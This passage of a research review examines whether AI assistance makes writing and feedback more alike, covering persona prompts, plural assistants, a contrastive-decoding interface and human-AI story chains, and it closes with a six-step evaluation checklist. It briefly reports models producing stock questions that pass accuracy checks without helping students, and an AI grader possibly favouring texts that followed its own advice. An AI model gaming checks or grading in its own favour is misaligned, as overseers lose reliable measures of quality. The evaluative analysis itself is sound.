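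After SFT, Qwen's comments had a similarity of 0.249, almost the same as the teachers' 0.246, but a quarter of Qwen's comments were inaccurate. The quality floor removed the bad comments before the similarity was calculated, so the score covers only the remaining ones. A diversity score for acceptable outputs can therefore look excellent while the model is getting worse. Reporting the share of acceptable outputs next to the score would reveal the decline.

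The surviving comments also overused questions, a habit the models had learned from teachers. After SFT, 41.5% of the models' comments contained a question, compared with 27% in the teachers' training data. The models repeated three-word phrases three to four times as often as teachers did. A stock question such as "Why is this relevant?" fits almost any essay, so it can pass an accuracy check without helping the student. Checking only the categories of comments would have missed this, because a stock question still counts as a question.

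DPO did little to improve the comments because the teachers' comments and the models' comments were obviously different in style. The models could therefore tell them apart almost immediately, without learning anything about which kind of feedback an essay needed.

### Ten personas for story ideas

Varied suggestions may not lead to varied finished work, because people choose among the suggestions and rewrite them. In Doshi and Hauser's experiment, everyone who had AI help received story ideas generated from the same prompt, and their stories became more alike. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (Wan and Kalman, 2025) extended that experiment by drawing the ideas from ten AI personas, which are written descriptions of imaginary authors.

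They had a model build the personas from 14 categories of traits, such as cultural background and thinking style. GPT-4o then wrote 30 three-sentence plots as each persona, all about adventures on other planets. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average similarity was 87.4 for plots by the same persona and 82.9 for plots by different personas. Thirty plots from Doshi and Hauser's original prompt scored 91.0. The most distinctive persona was Carlos, a comedy lover from the Caribbean, whose characters had to communicate with aliens through balloon animals.

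The personas may not account for all of the added variety. The older GPT-4 generated each plot from the original prompt separately, while GPT-4o generated each persona's plots as a list, which can itself add variety.

Next, Wan and Kalman asked 100 people in the UK to each write an eight-sentence story, and analysed 97 of the stories. Some wrote alone, some could request one plot from the pool of 300, and some up to five. Because software drew the plots at random, two writers were unlikely to start from the same idea.

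| Condition | Writers | Similarity to the group's average story | Change in Doshi and Hauser's experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 32 | 90.6 | – |
| One plot | 33 | 90.1 | +0.87 |
| Up to five plots | 32 | 90.2 | +0.72 |

Neither AI group differed significantly from the people who wrote alone. This is weak evidence that variety held, because an experiment of this size had only a 55% chance of detecting effects as large as the ones observed. The published results imply confidence intervals for the change in similarity of about −1.4 to +0.5 points with access to one plot, and about −1.3 to +0.6 with access to five. An increase in similarity as large as Doshi and Hauser's is therefore unlikely, but a smaller one is possible.

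One analysis suggested that stories were more varied when writers were given one AI plot than when they had no AI help (p = 0.019). A more cautious analysis, which used a single average for each story, found no significant difference between the three groups (p = 0.103). No group in the experiment received plots from the original prompt, so the comparison with uniform ideas depends on a separate experiment with different writers.

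Nobody rated the stories for quality. Wan and Kalman leave open for future research whether the gain in creativity that Doshi and Hauser reported remains when the ideas are more varied.

### One assistant or two

In *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance*, Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues (2026) varied the number of assistants instead of the ideas. They recruited 419 people to write a short argument and a short creative piece, and 247 passed their checks. Some wrote alone, some had one assistant (either Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.2), and the rest had both. When people had both, one assistant commented on the imagination and voice of creative pieces and the other on craft and structure. For arguments, one raised counterarguments and the other looked at logic and evidence.

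To compare ideas instead of wording, the researchers had a model reduce each text to three to five key points, then measured how similar these points were across writers. GPT-5.2 graded the quality of the texts.

| Condition | Similarity of ideas | Quality gain on a five-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.735 | – |
| One assistant | 0.748 | 0.33 |
| Two assistants | 0.737 | 0.23 |

People with one assistant had significantly more similar ideas than people who wrote alone (p = 0.033), while people with two assistants did not (p = 0.95). The direct comparison between the one-assistant and two-assistant groups, which tests whether two assistants preserve variety better than one, was not significant (p = 0.065). The result is promising but needs to be tested in a larger experiment.

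There was also little variety to recover, since using one assistant had raised similarity by only 0.013. This is likely because the assistants gave comments of no more than 50 words and left the writing to the person. In Jo and Raghavan's trials, most people instead asked the chatbot for a complete draft. A second assistant might help more there, or it might just supply another typical draft.

The pair differed from the single assistant in having both a second model and specialised roles. Giving one model both roles would show which change mattered. If most of the benefit came from the roles, a company could get it without paying for a second model.

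Both kinds of help improved quality, with no significant difference between them. GPT-5.2's grades agreed fairly well with those of two human raters on a sample of 83 texts, with rank correlations of 0.73 and 0.77. However, GPT-5.2 had also advised many of the writers, so it may have favoured texts that followed its advice. People were more likely to feel overwhelmed or confused with two assistants than with one, and they found a single assistant more helpful.

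### Showing people the common answer

In *Seeing the Hivemind*, Khan and Wester (2026) built an interface that shows users which answers are typical so that they can avoid them. One model, Qwen 2.5 7B, answers the user's request 12 times, and the interface places the answers on a map with similar ones close together. A "Yellow Zone" marks the area where they cluster. The map shows only where this one model repeats itself, not whether other models give similar answers or what other users have written.

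Users can add their own draft to the map. They can also move a slider, λ, that pushes new text away from the cluster. For each possible next token, the system calculates

adjusted score = score from the 7B model − λ × score from a 1.5B model

which penalises words that both models favour. The system also penalises phrases that recur in the 12 answers and excludes tokens to which the larger model gives a very low probability. When Khan and Wester turned off these last controls on fluency, the adjusted text became incoherent.

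They report that setting λ to 1.2 increased semantic diversity by 85% to 167%, depending on the task. That figure is the increase in distance from the centre of the 12 default answers, so it would be just as high if every new answer had moved to the same new place. The distance between the new answers themselves is a better measure of variety, and for creative writing it rose by only about 22%, from 0.40 to 0.49. A separate test at several slider settings shows how the two measures can part company. These are the results for creative writing:

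| λ | Distance from the default | Distance between new answers | Similarity to the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.293 | 0.404 | 0.417 |
| 0.6 | 0.390 | 0.489 | 0.332 |
| 1.2 | 0.466 | 0.499 | 0.310 |
| 1.8 | 0.509 | 0.465 | 0.274 |
| 2.4 | 0.500 | 0.424 | 0.288 |

At the highest setting, the answers were still far from the default but hardly more varied than at the start, and they had become less relevant to the request. A moderate setting of 0.6 gave nearly all the available variety with a smaller loss of relevance.

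In one study, 16 people who regularly used AI for creative work rated texts without knowing which system had written them. Texts written with λ at 1.2 averaged 3.60 out of 5 for usefulness and 3.92 for coherence, compared with 3.10 and 3.48 for the default. They also scored higher for originality (3.40 against 2.85), but the differences in originality between the four systems tested were not quite statistically significant. Each system supplied only one text per task, so a few lucky examples could have produced these results. The participants also didn't write anything with the tool, so its effect on finished work is unknown.

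Before anyone explained the map, four of the 16 participants understood that the Yellow Zone showed common answers, while six thought it showed the best ones. Someone who made that mistake would use the map to move towards the default. Khan and Wester suggest labelling such areas "common" to avoid implying they are "good".

### Which step to leave to a person

Another way to bring back variety is to give people one part of a job that AI otherwise does alone. In *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested which part this should be. Each story went through six steps: a plan, a draft, and two rounds of review and revision. A different person or a separate instance of GPT-4 Turbo carried out each step. The experiment had 333 human contributors and produced 427 story versions. Another 227 people rated the versions for creativity without knowing how they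 had been written.

Stories averaged 4.35 out of 7 for creativity and 0.53 for diversity, measured by embedding distance, when people did every step, compared with 5.10 and 0.19 when AI did every step. The AI was GPT-4 Turbo, an old model, run at a fairly low temperature of 0.5, so the gap in diversity may be different with current models.

Having a person write only the plan made the stories more varied, even after the AI drafted and revised them, and kept them as creative as those written entirely by AI. Having a person do the revisions also increased variety but lowered creativity. Measuring only variety would have missed that drop in creativity.

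Li, Hu and colleagues also recorded how each contributor changed the story. In the all-AI chains, 44% of the changes were paraphrases, whereas people more often dropped or transformed parts of the plot. Paraphrasing can change a text's embedding without changing what happens in it, so the small rise in diversity (0.024) over the AI's two revisions may not reflect any new ideas.

### A checking procedure

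The failures in these experiments suggest a six-step procedure. An evaluator should set the rules for rejection before seeing the results, including the largest remaining gap in variety and the largest loss of quality they would accept.

1. Measure a baseline without the remedy. This means collecting outputs from the same model under its usual settings, and work by people who had no AI, in equal numbers. Human baselines need checking, because participants may secretly use AI. Li, Hu and colleagues removed 40 of their 467 stories, partly because the same tale of a dragon and a world without pain kept appearing in separate chains. The groups may also differ from the start. Jo and Raghavan had people brainstorm before any of them could use AI, then compared the variety of these early outlines across groups. Reject the claim if the outputs are no more varied than under the model's usual settings,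 or if the confidence interval still allows an unacceptable gap between the remedy and the human baseline. A small study that finds "no significant difference" will often fail this test.

2. Apply the same quality floor to every source, and report how many outputs pass. Someone should also read a sample of the rejected human work. Reject the claim if the pass rate falls by more than the agreed amount, or if the extra variety disappears once the failures are gone. Qwen's essay comments after SFT would fail on the pass rate if the limit were a loss of five percentage points.

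3. Mask the superficial differences and count meaningful categories. The categories should come from the task, as the types of maths problem did, and people should check a sample of the labels. Reject the claim if the rare categories are still as rare as before, even if the embedding score has reached the human level. Reject it as well if the categories have recovered only because the model repeats a stock phrase in each one.

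4. Measure variation between users separately. Several people should do the task, each more than once. Reject the claim if only the variation within users has increased. A greater distance from the old default isn't enough either, because everyone may have moved to the same new one.

5. Ask people to rate the work without telling them how it was made. Reject the claim if quality falls by more than the agreed amount, and look at the best work as well as the average. In the metaphor experiment from *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, 351 people rated metaphors by 644 writers. AI-generated ideas raised the ratings for aptness and explanation by three to four points out of 100, even though the metaphors as a group became more alike. For novelty and surprise, native English speakers gained 7.5 points near the bottom of the range but only 4.5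 near the top, and non-native speakers gained only near the bottom. A higher average can therefore hide the fact that the most original work has hardly improved.

6. Repeat the check after every model update, with the same requests, human reference set, categories and embedding model. Reject the old claim if the gain doesn't appear again, however strong the first result was. Verbalized sampling, for example, increased variety in its original tests but reduced it for three of the four models in a later comparison. A company that tested the method once and then changed models could be making its outputs more alike with a prompt it had added to make them more varied.
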